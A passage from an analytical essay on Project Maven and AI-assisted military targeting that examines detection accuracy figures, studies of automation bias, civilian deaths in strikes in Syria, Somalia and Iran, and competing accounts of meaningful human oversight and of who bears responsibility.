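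After Google left, the data company Palantir took a leading role and built the Maven Smart System. *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026) describes the system as a single display that combines drone video with satellite, radar and other data. In *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare* (Hendrix, 2026), Manson explains that Cukor wanted to take AI directly to the people running operations instead of going through the intelligence agencies. She says that every US combatant command now uses the system. Each command directs American forces in a region or a field such as transport.

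In a 2026 letter, the deputy defense secretary wrote that the Maven Smart System would become a "program of record", a program with its own place in the Pentagon's long-term budget. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) reports the letter in a summary of an investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, a group that records civilian harm.

"Maven" can therefore mean the detection models or the whole display. When an official says that Maven supported a strike, a detector may have found the target, or an officer may have looked up a known target on a map. Only the first of these uses tests object detection.

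### Where the performance figures come from

Manson's *AI Warfare Is Already Here* (Bloomberg Businessweek, 2024) reports the best-known comparison of Maven with people. Soldiers of the Army's 18th Airborne Corps correctly identified a tank 84 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for Maven, which fell below 30 per cent in snow. These percentages seem closest to recall, and without a false-alarm rate they can't show how many alerts would be wrong. They are also for tanks, which are much easier to tell from civilian traffic than a pickup carrying fighters.

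Manson's book reports worse results for the first models. According to Bot Mutiny's summary, their detection accuracy was below 30 per cent, and sometimes below 10 per cent, in new terrain with uncertain conditions. "Accuracy" here could mean recall, in which case a figure of 30 per cent would mean that the software missed seven trucks in ten. It could also mean precision, in which case three alerts in ten would be correct, a higher share than in the example of 10,000 vehicles.

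The claim that 20 people can do the work of 2,000 comes from Emelia Probasco's *Building the Tech Coalition* (2024), a study of the 18th Airborne Corps for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. She compared the corps' targeting staff in exercises, who used the Maven Smart System, with the much larger staff that chose targets in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The figure is an estimate of how many people it takes to manage targets, and does not measure how well software finds objects in video or how many of the targets are correct.

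Republic World's *Maven Smart System Explained* repeats the staffing claim and adds that targeting information that once took 12 hours now arrives in under a minute. It gives no source for either claim. The second figure measures only speed and doesn't show whether the targets are correct.

Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, made a larger claim during the war with Iran. He said that planning about 1,000 targets for the 2003 war took 50 to 100 people six months, and that one person had now done the equivalent work for twice as many in two weeks. That is 1,300 to 2,600 times as many targets per person per week. Sankar also said that the technology makes American soldiers 50 times more productive than the adversary, a different comparison for which he gave no basis. His 50 to 100 planners are also far fewer than Probasco's 2,000. Sankar was describing his own company's product,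 and his figures are too inconsistent to show how much labour it saves.

Public research gives a better idea of how hard aerial detection still is. In *UAV-DETR* (2025), Huaxiang Zhang and colleagues tested a new detector on VisDrone, a set of pictures taken by small drones over Chinese cities. They measured average precision, which combines precision at many levels of recall. The best version scored about 51 per cent under the usual half-overlap threshold for matching a predicted box to a labelled one, and about 32 per cent when the score also included stricter thresholds.

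These scores do not transfer directly to a Reaper, which films from much farther away and often in infrared. VisDrone also requires the detector to distinguish between ten similar classes, such as vans and cars, and many of its objects are tiny. A military detector looking for one kind of vehicle could do better. But the Pentagon does not appear to have published comparable scores for Maven, so outsiders cannot tell how far it has improved since the 60 per cent figure from 2024.

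### Automation bias

Automation bias means accepting a machine's output, or the lack of an alert, instead of checking for oneself. Someone who accepts a false alert makes an error of commission, while overlooking a truck because the software didn't mark it is an error of omission.

Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick tested how people respond when a computer misses an event and when it gives a wrong recommendation in *Does Automation Bias Decision-Making?* (1999). Students monitored gauges in a simulated flight, some with a computer that pointed out events and recommended responses. The computer was usually right, but it failed to mention a few events. Students who had its help responded correctly to 59 per cent of those events, compared with 97 per cent for students working without it. When the computer gave a wrong recommendation, students followed it about two-thirds of the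 time, although the other gauges showed the correct answer.

Expertise reduces the problem but does not remove it. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Thomas Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists classify breast scans with suggestions that they believed came from an AI system. When the suggestion was correct, radiologists at every level of experience were right about 80 per cent of the time. When it was wrong, the least experienced were right only 20 per cent of the time and the most experienced 46 per cent. Like drone video, scans require a trained person to interpret an unclear picture. But analysts may never learn who was in a truck, whereas radiologists eventually learn what many of their patients had.

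*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (2024), by Colin Holbrook and colleagues, reports a similar result from an experiment closer to a drone strike. Volunteers briefly saw pictures of targets with symbols that marked them as enemies or civilians. They then had to recall which was which and decide whether to fire from a simulated drone. A robot gave its opinion, which was in fact random. Volunteers reversed their decision in most cases when it disagreed with them, and their accuracy fell from about 70 per cent to about 50. They were relying on memory and could not look again, so a crew with live video should have more reason to resist, but a crew that has lost sight of the target could be in much the same position as the volunteers.

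In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024), Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn describe a much larger test, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants had to identify aircraft as friendly or hostile, and some received advice from either an AI system or a human analyst. The researchers also varied how competent the adviser sounded, which affected whether people took the advice.

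People who knew least about AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little were the most prone to automation bias, and the effect levelled off among those who knew most. Short familiarisation courses may therefore leave people with just enough knowledge to trust the software too much. Knowledge of AI was not randomly assigned, so some other difference between the groups could explain part of the pattern. The participants were also members of the public answering a survey.

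More training does not necessarily prevent the bias. Ihsan Qazi and colleagues tested 44 doctors who had taken a course on using AI (*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 2025). All of them could consult a language model's advice on six cases, but for half the doctors the advice contained deliberate errors in three cases. Those given the flawed advice scored 73 per cent on average, compared with 85 per cent for doctors whose advice had no errors. The gap shows that bad advice did harm, but it does not show that good advice would have been worse than none.

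None of these experiments used Maven or Reaper analysts, so they do not show how many false alerts those analysts accept. A unit could measure this by mixing clips with known answers into the analysts' work and hiding the software's label until the analyst has recorded a judgement. Hiding the label would also preserve some of the independence that the watchers at Uruzgan lost.

### The vehicle at Barisha

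On the night of 26 October 2019, American special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha, in north-western Syria. About 300 metres away, two friends were driving a farm worker named Barakat home from an olive press. Helicopters fired on their vehicle. Barakat lost his right arm, and both his friends, Khaled Mustafa Qurmo and Khaled Abdel Majid Qurmo, died.

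Most of the surveillance that night focused on the compound. Shabibi (2026) reports in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* that Maven detected a vehicle that human watchers had missed, and that the ground commander then called in the attack. He credits Manson's book with revealing Maven's role. The military rejected Barakat's claim of harm. It opened a second review after an investigation by the American broadcaster NPR, but has never released the results.

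If this account is right, the software correctly detected a vehicle, and its purpose is to find what people overlook. The mistake was treating the people in the vehicle as a threat. In a test of vehicle detection, the alert would count as correct and improve Maven's score.

The case also shows that an alert can lead to an attack without automation bias. The commander may have accepted the alert as a sign of danger without checking the video, or he may have checked the video and misread it. During a raid, an unexpected vehicle 300 metres away would worry a commander however he learned of it. But without the alert, the attack might not have happened, because nobody else had noticed the vehicle.

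Officials have acknowledged Maven's role in at least one later set of strikes. On the night of 2 February 2024, American aircraft attacked more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Airwars reports that Schuyler Moore, the chief technology officer of US Central Command, which directs American forces in the Middle East, said that month that Maven's algorithms had helped identify the targets. The strikes killed Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student, whom The Independent's *‘We want to use it for everything’* (2026) calls the first civilian known to have died in strikes with acknowledged AI assistance. The military later judged it "more likely than not" that two civilians had died, according to Newswav's *AI, a dead student, and US airstrikes*. Moore's statement covers the strikes as a group, so it does not show that the software flagged the place where al-Rawi died.

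### Civilian deaths in Somalia

Single cases cannot show whether Maven makes strikes more or less dangerous to civilians. On 18 November 2026, The Intercept and Airwars published an attempt to study a whole campaign. Shabibi compared Airwars' records for the two years on either side of December 2017, when, according to Manson, Maven arrived at Baledogle airbase in Somalia. Bot Mutiny gives the counts.

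| | Two years before Maven | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed, minimum | 25 | 79 |
| Minimum deaths per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian casualties | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Deaths per strike are calculated from the first two rows. Much of the increase in civilian deaths came from the larger number of strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians, so the additional strikes account for about 35 of the 54 additional deaths. The other 19 came from the higher number of deaths per strike.

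That higher toll could easily have arisen by chance, even if the risk in each strike had stayed the same, because the numbers are small. One in seven of 64 strikes is about nine, and one in five of 153 is about 31.

The rules for strikes also changed in March 2017, when President Trump declared part of Somalia an area of active hostilities. Brian Castner of Amnesty International explained on Democracy Now! that this replaced a standard requiring officials to have near certainty before a strike. The Pentagon also lowered the level of command that could approve strikes (Oladipo, 2026, *Why US airstrikes in Somalia are reaching record levels under Trump*). The looser rules applied for about nine months of the earlier period and all of the later one. They could explain both more strikes and more deaths per strike.

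Strikes were already increasing before Maven arrived. The Bureau of Investigative Journalism counted at least 161 in Yemen and Somalia in Trump's first year, more than three times the number in the year before, according to an article preserved in Airwars' *Civilian Casualties*. Almost all of that year had passed before the software reached Somalia. The count combines two countries, but the increase fits a change of policy better than a change of technology.

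People also continued to make fatal mistakes by themselves after Maven's arrival. On 1 April 2018, a drone strike in Somalia killed Luul Dahir Mohamed, aged 22, and her four-year-old daughter, Mariam Shilow Muse. The Intercept's *Secret Pentagon Investigation Found No One at Fault in Drone Strike* (2023) describes a military team that watched live video of everyone who got into the truck and mistook the woman and child for one adult man. That mistake is enough to explain both deaths. The Pentagon's inquiry found that the team had followed standard procedures.

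The counts are uncertain. New America's *An Alleged Turkish Strike in Somalia Emphasizes the Challenge of Tracking Strikes* warns that other countries also operate in Somalia, so Airwars may attribute some of their strikes to the United States. An archived version of Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* gives 91 to 167 civilian deaths since 2007 for incidents with fair or confirmed evidence. The two minimums in the comparison add up to 104 for four years alone, more than the minimum of 91 for the whole campaign, so Airwars must have revised its records or included some incidents with weaker evidence. The American military had confirmed only five deaths.

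Shabibi acknowledges that other factors contributed and that the number of strikes aided by Maven is classified. He concludes that there is no evidence the software reduced harm. The data support that conclusion, but they don't show that Maven caused the rise. Maven could have contributed by finding more targets, which was one of its aims, and an early model with many false alerts could have contributed by identifying the wrong targets. But the developers first trained the models on thousands of hours of footage from Somalia, so the very low accuracy in new terrain may not apply there. A fair test would compare strikes that used Maven with others carried out in the same months and under the same rules, and only the Pentagon has the records for that.

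In the part of its reply that Bot Mutiny quotes, Palantir said its technology was "critical" to deterring war and protecting civilians but did not address the Somali figures. The investigation included no reply from the Pentagon. According to Oladipo, US Africa Command, which runs the campaign, had already stopped giving reporters casualty estimates by February 2026 and described the pause as temporary.

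### AI-assisted targeting in the war with Iran

Central Command has said it is using various AI tools against Iran, which it says have cut some processes from hours or days to as little as seconds. It has also said that American forces struck about 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Manson told Hendrix in April 2026 that the total had passed 12,000, but that the number was not necessarily a result of AI.

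Central Command had not named the tools when Manson spoke. She has reported that they were the Maven Smart System, with computer vision and Claude, a large language model made by the American company Anthropic. Republic World also states that Claude ranks targets by importance, again without a source. Central Command's statements establish that it used AI, but the names of the systems come from journalists, and the evidence for what each system contributed to particular targets is much weaker.

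On the first day, an American strike at a girls' primary school in the southern city of Minab killed more than 170 people, most of them children. Democracy Now! reported at the end of March that the Pentagon was investigating whether Maven had played a role. Democrats in Congress also asked Defense Secretary Hegseth for a detailed account of AI use in the campaign, according to *Как Project Maven внедрил ИИ в цепочку поражения целей*, a Russian translation of Lewis-Kraus's New Yorker review of Manson's book.

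Lewis-Kraus also describes the technologist Kevin Baker's argument that the attention to Claude distracted people from Maven's much longer role in automating the choice of targets. Baker is right that a language model is only one possible source of error. A detector could have misclassified an image, an old record could have described the building wrongly, or an officer could have approved the target too quickly. Public evidence does not show which of these, if any, happened at Minab.

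The pace of the strikes doesn't show how well people checked the targets. A thousand strikes in a day is one every 86 seconds, but reviewing each target for ten minutes would take only 167 hours of work, or 21 eight-hour shifts, and planners had probably prepared many of the targets before the war. The military had enough people to do that much checking. Only records that the Pentagon has not released would show whether they did it, and whether they consulted anything besides the software's own display.

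## What counts as human oversight, and who is responsible when it fails

Officials usually answer worries about military AI by saying that people remain in charge. When Bloomberg News reported on the Pentagon's revised targeting doctrine in June 2026, an official replied that "a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions", according to NDTV. Officials offer this as evidence that the systems are safe and that someone will answer for mistakes. It takes four steps to get from a person's presence to those conclusions:

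1. A person takes each consequential decision.
2. That person has the information, time, skill and authority to decide otherwise.
3. The person therefore catches the errors.
4. If an error gets through, someone is therefore rightly responsible for it.

The last two steps depend on the second. A commander who cannot see the child in the courtyard has no reason to call off the attack, and it would be unfair to blame that commander for missing the child.

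### How well the argument holds up

A person decides to fire a Reaper's missile, but earlier choices can matter as much. At Uruzgan, the sensor operator kept the camera mostly on one of the three vehicles, and nobody treated this as a decision about an attack. Some of these choices are automated. When a detector discards a stretch of video, no person decides that those particular minutes are unimportant.

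A first step that is easier to defend is that a person either makes each decision or sets the rule a machine uses to make it. For example, somebody chose the detector's threshold, and a pilot stored the lost-link plan. But this version moves much of the responsibility from the crew to engineers, planners and supervisors, who may be nowhere near the mission.

The second step fails clearly at Uruzgan. The ground commander had the authority to stop the attack but no video. The lawyer at Kandahar had the video and read it well but had no quick way to reach the commander. The screeners noticed the children but had no authority. Together, these people had nearly everything they needed for a good decision, but no single person did. At Nogales, the pilot had full control of the aircraft but too little training to work out what was wrong with it.

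Even a person who has all four things can miss an error. The people directing the Kabul strike had live video and about eight hours to watch the car, but still mistook an aid worker for a bomber. Many volunteers in the experiments on automation bias also missed errors, following a computer's wrong advice even though the correct answer was in front of them.

Oversight does sometimes work. The day officer at Kandahar soon doubted that the vehicles were a threat, and his headquarters was arranging to stop and search them when the helicopters fired. But nobody outside the military can calculate how often people catch such errors, because missions that end without an attack rarely become public. If crews came close to attacking 100 groups of civilians and oversight stopped 95 of the attacks, the public would hear of five disasters. It would also hear of five if crews came close 25 times and oversight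 stopped 20. Oversight would have caught 95 per cent of the errors in the first case and 80 per cent in the second, but outsiders could not tell the two cases apart.

### "Appropriate levels of human judgment"

Since 2012, Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, has required designers to build autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive also requires controls that show trained operators which actions they must perform and which the system will perform, give clear feedback on the system's status, and include clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

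The console at Nogales had frozen readings and a lever that changed function, so it would probably have failed all three tests. But the directive does not apply to unarmed aircraft like the one this console controlled. It covers the armed Reaper itself, though not laser-guided munitions that an operator steers, which seem to include the Reaper's Hellfire missiles. It also excludes systems that are not weapons, probably including a detector that only marks vehicles on a screen, even if a commander then attacks one of those vehicles.

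The directive never defines "appropriate". According to Just Security, the US mission to the United Nations said in 2016 that the vagueness was deliberate, because the right level of judgment depends on the conditions in which a weapon operates. Human Rights Watch (2023) criticised the revised directive for repeating the term without clarifying it.

A ship's crew may have seconds to shoot down an incoming missile, while a Reaper crew may have all day to watch a house, so the same minimum standard of human judgment would not suit both. But without any minimum, it is very hard to show that a particular crew exercised too little judgment. The Pentagon could set different minimums for different kinds of attack, such as requiring a second independent identification before a planned strike on a house.

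The wording does not appear to have changed publicly in 2025 or 2026, although the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) orders the Pentagon to update the directive. The memorandum does not use the phrase about human judgment. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", meaning that someone can monitor how a system operates and what results, and take corrective action. This is close to oversight, but it does not cover whether the person has the time or skill to use the controls. The memorandum also makes commanders accountable, but the passage concerns censorship, surveillance and Americans' civil liberties, and does not mention mistaken attacks on civilians abroad.

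According to NDTV, the revised targeting doctrine says that decisions made with AI need "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not supply them. It also predicts that AI will shorten the time between finding a target and attacking it. That could leave a reviewer less time to disagree, unless commanders use some of the time saved for checking.

Congress may turn the Pentagon's phrase into law. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* describes a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee finished marking up on 10 June 2026. The bill would require the department to ensure that personnel exercise appropriate levels of human judgment, and to design and use the systems so that people keep "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". If Congress passed it, the Pentagon could no longer drop the requirement by rewriting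 its own directive. The draft is also an improvement because it covers how the military uses a system as well as how engineers design it. But unless Congress also defined "appropriate", commanders would still have trouble knowing what the law requires.

America's allies use similar wording. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional education site, cites Britain's requirement for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's for "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Britain's defence ministry also uses the term "meaningful human control", which it says comes through "context-appropriate human involvement".

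### Meaningful human control

The campaign group Article 36 brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. Article 36 used it more as a demand than as a definition, and philosophers have since tried to work out what such control requires. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave the most influential answer in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (2018). They set two conditions, which they call tracking and tracing.

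A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the moral reasons of the people who design and use it, and to the relevant facts about its surroundings. The system can include people, procedures and organisations as well as machines. Suppose a commander would not want to attack a house with a child inside. If a child walks into the courtyard, something in the system should stop the attack, whether that is the sensor operator, a lawyer or a piece of software.

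The tracing condition requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. That person must also recognise that others could rightly hold them responsible for those effects. Even a general would not satisfy the condition if they deployed software without understanding its limits.

On this account, requiring someone to press a button guarantees very little control, because that person may not understand what the system is doing. Control can also be meaningful when nobody is pressing anything. The account's weakness is that tracking is difficult to measure. A military can always say that its system responds to the right reasons until a strike shows otherwise, and people in the same organisation may disagree about which reasons are right.

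### Conditions for the person doing the overseeing

Other researchers have started from the individual overseer. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024), Sarah Sterz, Kevin Baum and colleagues propose that an effective overseer needs four things:

- **Causal power:** the ability to change what the system does or what follows from it.
- **Epistemic access:** enough knowledge of the system and the situation to see what needs changing.
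- **Self-control:** the ability to act on a decision, which fatigue or boredom can weaken.
- **Fitting intentions:** a willingness to do the job that oversight is for.

The first two overlap with the second step of the original argument, but the others, self-control and intentions, add to it. A Predator crew member close to falling asleep at the console may have every control and screen but not enough self-control to use them. McHale's investigator thought the crew at Uruzgan were inclined to confirm a target, which bears on their intentions as overseers.

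Ben Green, in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), doubts that listing requirements is enough. He surveyed 41 policies and argued that people often cannot perform the oversight these policies rely on, so a human reviewer can make a flawed system look acceptable without making it safer. He wanted agencies to show that their proposed oversight works before adopting a system. The policies he surveyed came from civilian government, but his objection applies with more force to a strike, because a court can reverse a wrong decision about welfare benefits but cannot undo a killing.

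The table applies the Pentagon's standard, tracking and tracing, and the four conditions to three situations. The judgements are interpretations, because none of these accounts was written about these crews.

| Situation | Directive 3000.09 | Tracking and tracing | Sterz and colleagues' conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| The ground commander at Uruzgan approves the attack | Probably met, because the equipment let people exercise judgment | Tracking fails, because reports of children and of vehicles leaving did not stop the attack | Not met, because the commander lacked information |
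| A Reaper circles on a sound lost-link plan | Met, as long as it attacks nothing that an operator has not selected | Met, because the plan reflects the pilot's reasons and the pilot can answer for it | Not met until the link returns, because nobody can intervene |
| A reviewer approves alerts without knowing how often the software is wrong | Unclear | Tracing fails, unless someone else in the chain understands the software | Not met, because the reviewer lacks knowledge of the system |

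The two academic accounts disagree about whether a drone is still under human control when it loses its link and flies a stored route. The tracking and tracing account seems right that it is, because a pilot who has stored a safe route has already done the important part of the job, and crews could hardly fly by satellite if every interruption counted as a loss of human control. But a plan can deal only with what its writer foresaw. During an attack, a family may arrive at any moment, so it is safer to require someone who can still intervene.

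The disagreement over Uruzgan is mainly between the directive and the other two accounts. The four conditions are more useful for deciding what to fix, because they identify what each person lacked. The commander needed the video, and the lawyer needed a radio link. Tracking better describes the failure as a whole, because a unit could equip and train each person well and still lose a warning as it passed from one person to the next.

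### The case for remote crews

Bradley Strawser, a philosopher and former Air Force officer, gave the best-known ethical defence of these aircraft in *Moral Predators* (2010). He begins with a principle of unnecessary risk, which says that someone who orders another person to do something worthwhile should not expose them to lethal danger unless the danger helps achieve the aim in a way that safer means cannot. A police chief with a bomb-disposal robot should therefore not send an officer to cut the wires. Likewise, if a military action is just and a drone can carry it out as well as a crewed aircraft, Strawser thinks the military has a duty to send the drone.

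The duty would no longer hold if flying remotely made crews worse at distinguishing civilians from fighters. Strawser expected the opposite, and there are good reasons to agree with him. A fighter pilot may be under fire, short of fuel and looking at a small display while flying the aircraft. A Reaper crew never has to shoot first to save itself. It can keep the aircraft circling for hours, hand over to a fresh crew, ask a lawyer and let a doubtful target drive off. Supervisors can watch the same video, and investigators can later check the crew's account against the recording, so a crew that knows this has a reason to behave well.

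The Uruzgan and Kabul crews had most of these advantages, so the advantages are not enough by themselves. Distance removed the crews' fear for themselves, but they still feared for the people they were protecting, who were soldiers at Khod in the first case and the crowds and troops at Kabul airport in the second. The hours of watching also gave the observers time to grow more confident in a mistaken belief.

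Still, two well-documented disasters cannot show that drones are more dangerous to civilians than crewed aircraft. The public knows so much about Uruzgan largely because the crew's conversation was recorded. A jet that drops a bomb leaves a much less detailed record of why its pilot thought the target was hostile.

Lisa Ling (2024), in *Accountability in Data-Centric Warfare*, rejects the case for remote crews. She is a former technical sergeant who worked on the network that carries and processes the drones' data, after the Air Force absorbed her communications unit into the drone programme. She later travelled to Afghanistan to see the effects of that work. She does not believe that people on the other side of the world can have the situation awareness to tell who is an enemy in a counterinsurgency, where fighters live among civilians. She also objects that a person facing a missile from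 a Reaper has no way to surrender, and that "telecommuting to combat" makes it too easy for politicians to choose war.

Her objection about surrender applies to most air strikes, whoever flies the aircraft. Her objection about politicians is more serious, but it concerns the decision to go to war, and a similar one could be made about anything that protects soldiers, including body armour. Her account of situation awareness goes directly against Strawser's condition. She knew the network first-hand as a technician, but she did not fly the aircraft, and her experience cannot show how the network's errors compare with those of fighter pilots.

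### Drones compared with crewed aircraft

Larry Lewis, a researcher at the Center for Naval Analyses who advised the American military on civilian casualties, compared drone strikes with strikes by crewed aircraft in Afghanistan from mid-2010 to mid-2011. He used classified records of the strikes and the military's records of the civilian casualties they caused. *The Guardian* reported his finding in July 2013. According to the study's unclassified summary, drone strikes were "an order of magnitude more likely", or about ten times as likely, to cause civilian casualties per engagement.

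The two kinds of aircraft were operating in the same country in the same year, and Lewis had access to records that outside groups lacked. This makes his study much stronger than a comparison of press reports. But the numbers remain classified, so other researchers cannot check them. By the Air Force's count, drones fired only about one in 20 of the weapons that aircraft released in Afghanistan in 2011, so a handful of bad strikes could change the drones' rate considerably.

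Drones and crewed aircraft may also have flown different missions. Suppose, using invented figures, that any strike in a village has a 15 per cent chance of harming civilians and any strike in open country has a 0.5 per cent chance, whichever aircraft carries it out. If 60 per cent of drone strikes and 3 per cent of crewed strikes were in villages, the overall risks would be 9.2 per cent and 0.9 per cent. Drones would look ten times as dangerous although they were no worse in either setting. But this example assumes that the share of strikes in villages was 20 times as high for drones as for crewed aircraft. Different missions could easily explain part of Lewis's ratio, but they would have to be very different to explain all of it.

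Casualty counts may overstate or understate the harm drones cause compared with other aircraft. A drone often stays after a strike and films the survivors, so the military may discover a larger share of the casualties from drone strikes than from other strikes. But a count based on which aircraft fired would miss a drone crew's part in a strike like the one at Uruzgan, which would be recorded as a helicopter strike. That attack came too early to be included in Lewis's data.

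In *Changing of the Guard* (2013), Lewis and Sarah Holewinski, who led an organisation that works to protect civilians in war, thought one reason for the difference was that drone operators and analysts had limited training in how to avoid harming civilians. If so, the difference came partly from how the Air Force expanded its drone force, and better training could have reduced it. Strawser could accept this and say that the military has a duty to train the crews. But for that year in Afghanistan, Lewis's finding is strong evidence against the assumption that remote crews would be at least as careful.

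A later, much weaker comparison found an even larger ratio. Micah Zenko and Amelia Mae Wolf, in *Drones Kill More Civilians Than Pilots Do* (2016), estimated that drone strikes in Pakistan, Yemen and Somalia killed about 35 times as many civilians per attack as crewed aircraft did in conventional wars such as those in Iraq and Syria. The campaigns had different targets, rules and sources of casualty figures, so the type of aircraft may explain little of the difference. No public study appears to have repeated Lewis's comparison using later military records. His ratio is now 15 years old, and applying it to the Reaper crews of 2026 would be a mistake.

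Lewis himself drew a broader lesson from civilian casualties in *Redefining Human Control* (2018). He argued that people control the use of force throughout the targeting process, and that a policy concerned only with the final decision to fire would miss many chances to prevent harm.

### Who takes the blame

Being responsible for a death can mean having caused it, deserving blame for it, having a duty to explain it, or owing compensation for it. The American military made payments for the dead at Uruzgan, but that did not settle who deserved the blame. The fourth step of the original argument is about blame, and it can go wrong if the wrong person is blamed or nobody is.

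In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Elish names the first of these failures after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that when a complicated automated system fails, the nearest human operator may take the blame despite having had limited control over the failure, which protects the system and the organisation behind it. In two of her examples, the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, public accounts focused on the operators even though the design of the equipment had helped to confuse them.

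The Nogales crash fits this pattern only in part. Early press reports blamed the pilot, but the investigators also criticised the console and its manufacturer. The pilot deserved some of the blame, because following the checklist would have prevented the crash, but may still have received more than a fair share.

Elish's doctoral study of drone operations helps to explain how blame can also disappear. Between 2010 and 2015, she spent 14 months with Air Force officers, contractors and others in six places in the United States, studying drone warfare as divided labour. She argues that automation tends to hide people's work more than it removes it. When dozens of people each contribute a message, a camera movement or a line on a map, each can do their job acceptably and the strike can still kill a family. The political scientist Dennis Thompson had described this in 1980 as the "problem of many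 hands".

After the Kabul strike, General Kenneth McKenzie, who commanded American forces in the region, said publicly that he was fully responsible. In December 2021 Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin accepted his commanders' advice not to punish anyone. The investigation had found mistakes by several people, but no single mistake that seemed to deserve punishment. The inquiry into the 2018 strike that killed a mother and daughter in Somalia ended similarly, finding that the team had followed standard procedures.

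Ling thinks AI will make it harder to find out who was responsible. She contrasts AI with Aegis, the Navy's system for defending ships, which can fire automatically if its crew sets it to. By her account, Aegis uses simple criteria and logs its actions, and the ship's commander is responsible for what it fires. In July 1988 the crew of the cruiser USS Vincennes mistook an Iranian airliner for a fighter and shot it down, killing 290 people. The system's records showed the airliner climbing, contrary to what some of the crew had reported, so investigators could establish what the crew had got wrong. With an AI targeting system, secrecy or complexity may make it impossible to find out why the software chose a target.

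Good records are valuable, but the Vincennes case shows that they may lead to few consequences. The United States paid compensation to the victims' families without accepting legal liability, and the Navy later gave the ship's captain a medal for his time in command. A recording also helps only the people who can see it. The Predator's video of the Uruzgan strike has not been released, so the families of those killed cannot use it to challenge the official account.

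Defenders of the present system reply that people well above the crew can already be held responsible. Under the doctrine of command responsibility, a commander can be guilty of a subordinate's war crime if the commander knew or should have known of it and failed to prevent or punish it. Military investigations can also criticise people who committed no crime. McHale's inquiry found fault with command posts as well as the Predator's crew, and McChrystal reprimanded Army officers. After the crew of an AC-130 gunship attacked a hospital in the Afghan city of Kunduz in 2015 and killed 42 people, the military disciplined 16 service members, including a general.

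These cases show that the nearest human does not always take all the blame. But the legal doctrine of command responsibility requires a crime, and an honest misidentification is usually not a war crime. The inspector general found no breach of the laws of war in the Kabul strike, so the doctrine did not apply. Reprimands can cover conduct that is not a crime, but the military that carried out the strike decides whether to issue them.

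Investigators could assign blame more fairly if they first established what training or information each person lacked and who should have provided it. The officer in charge at Kandahar overnight was inexperienced, so some of the blame for his passivity belongs to whoever gave him the post without enough training. The commander at Khod chose to leave his video receiver behind, so he is partly responsible for what he could not see. If a reviewer approves a false alert because nobody measured the software's error rate, the people who put the software into service should be held responsible.
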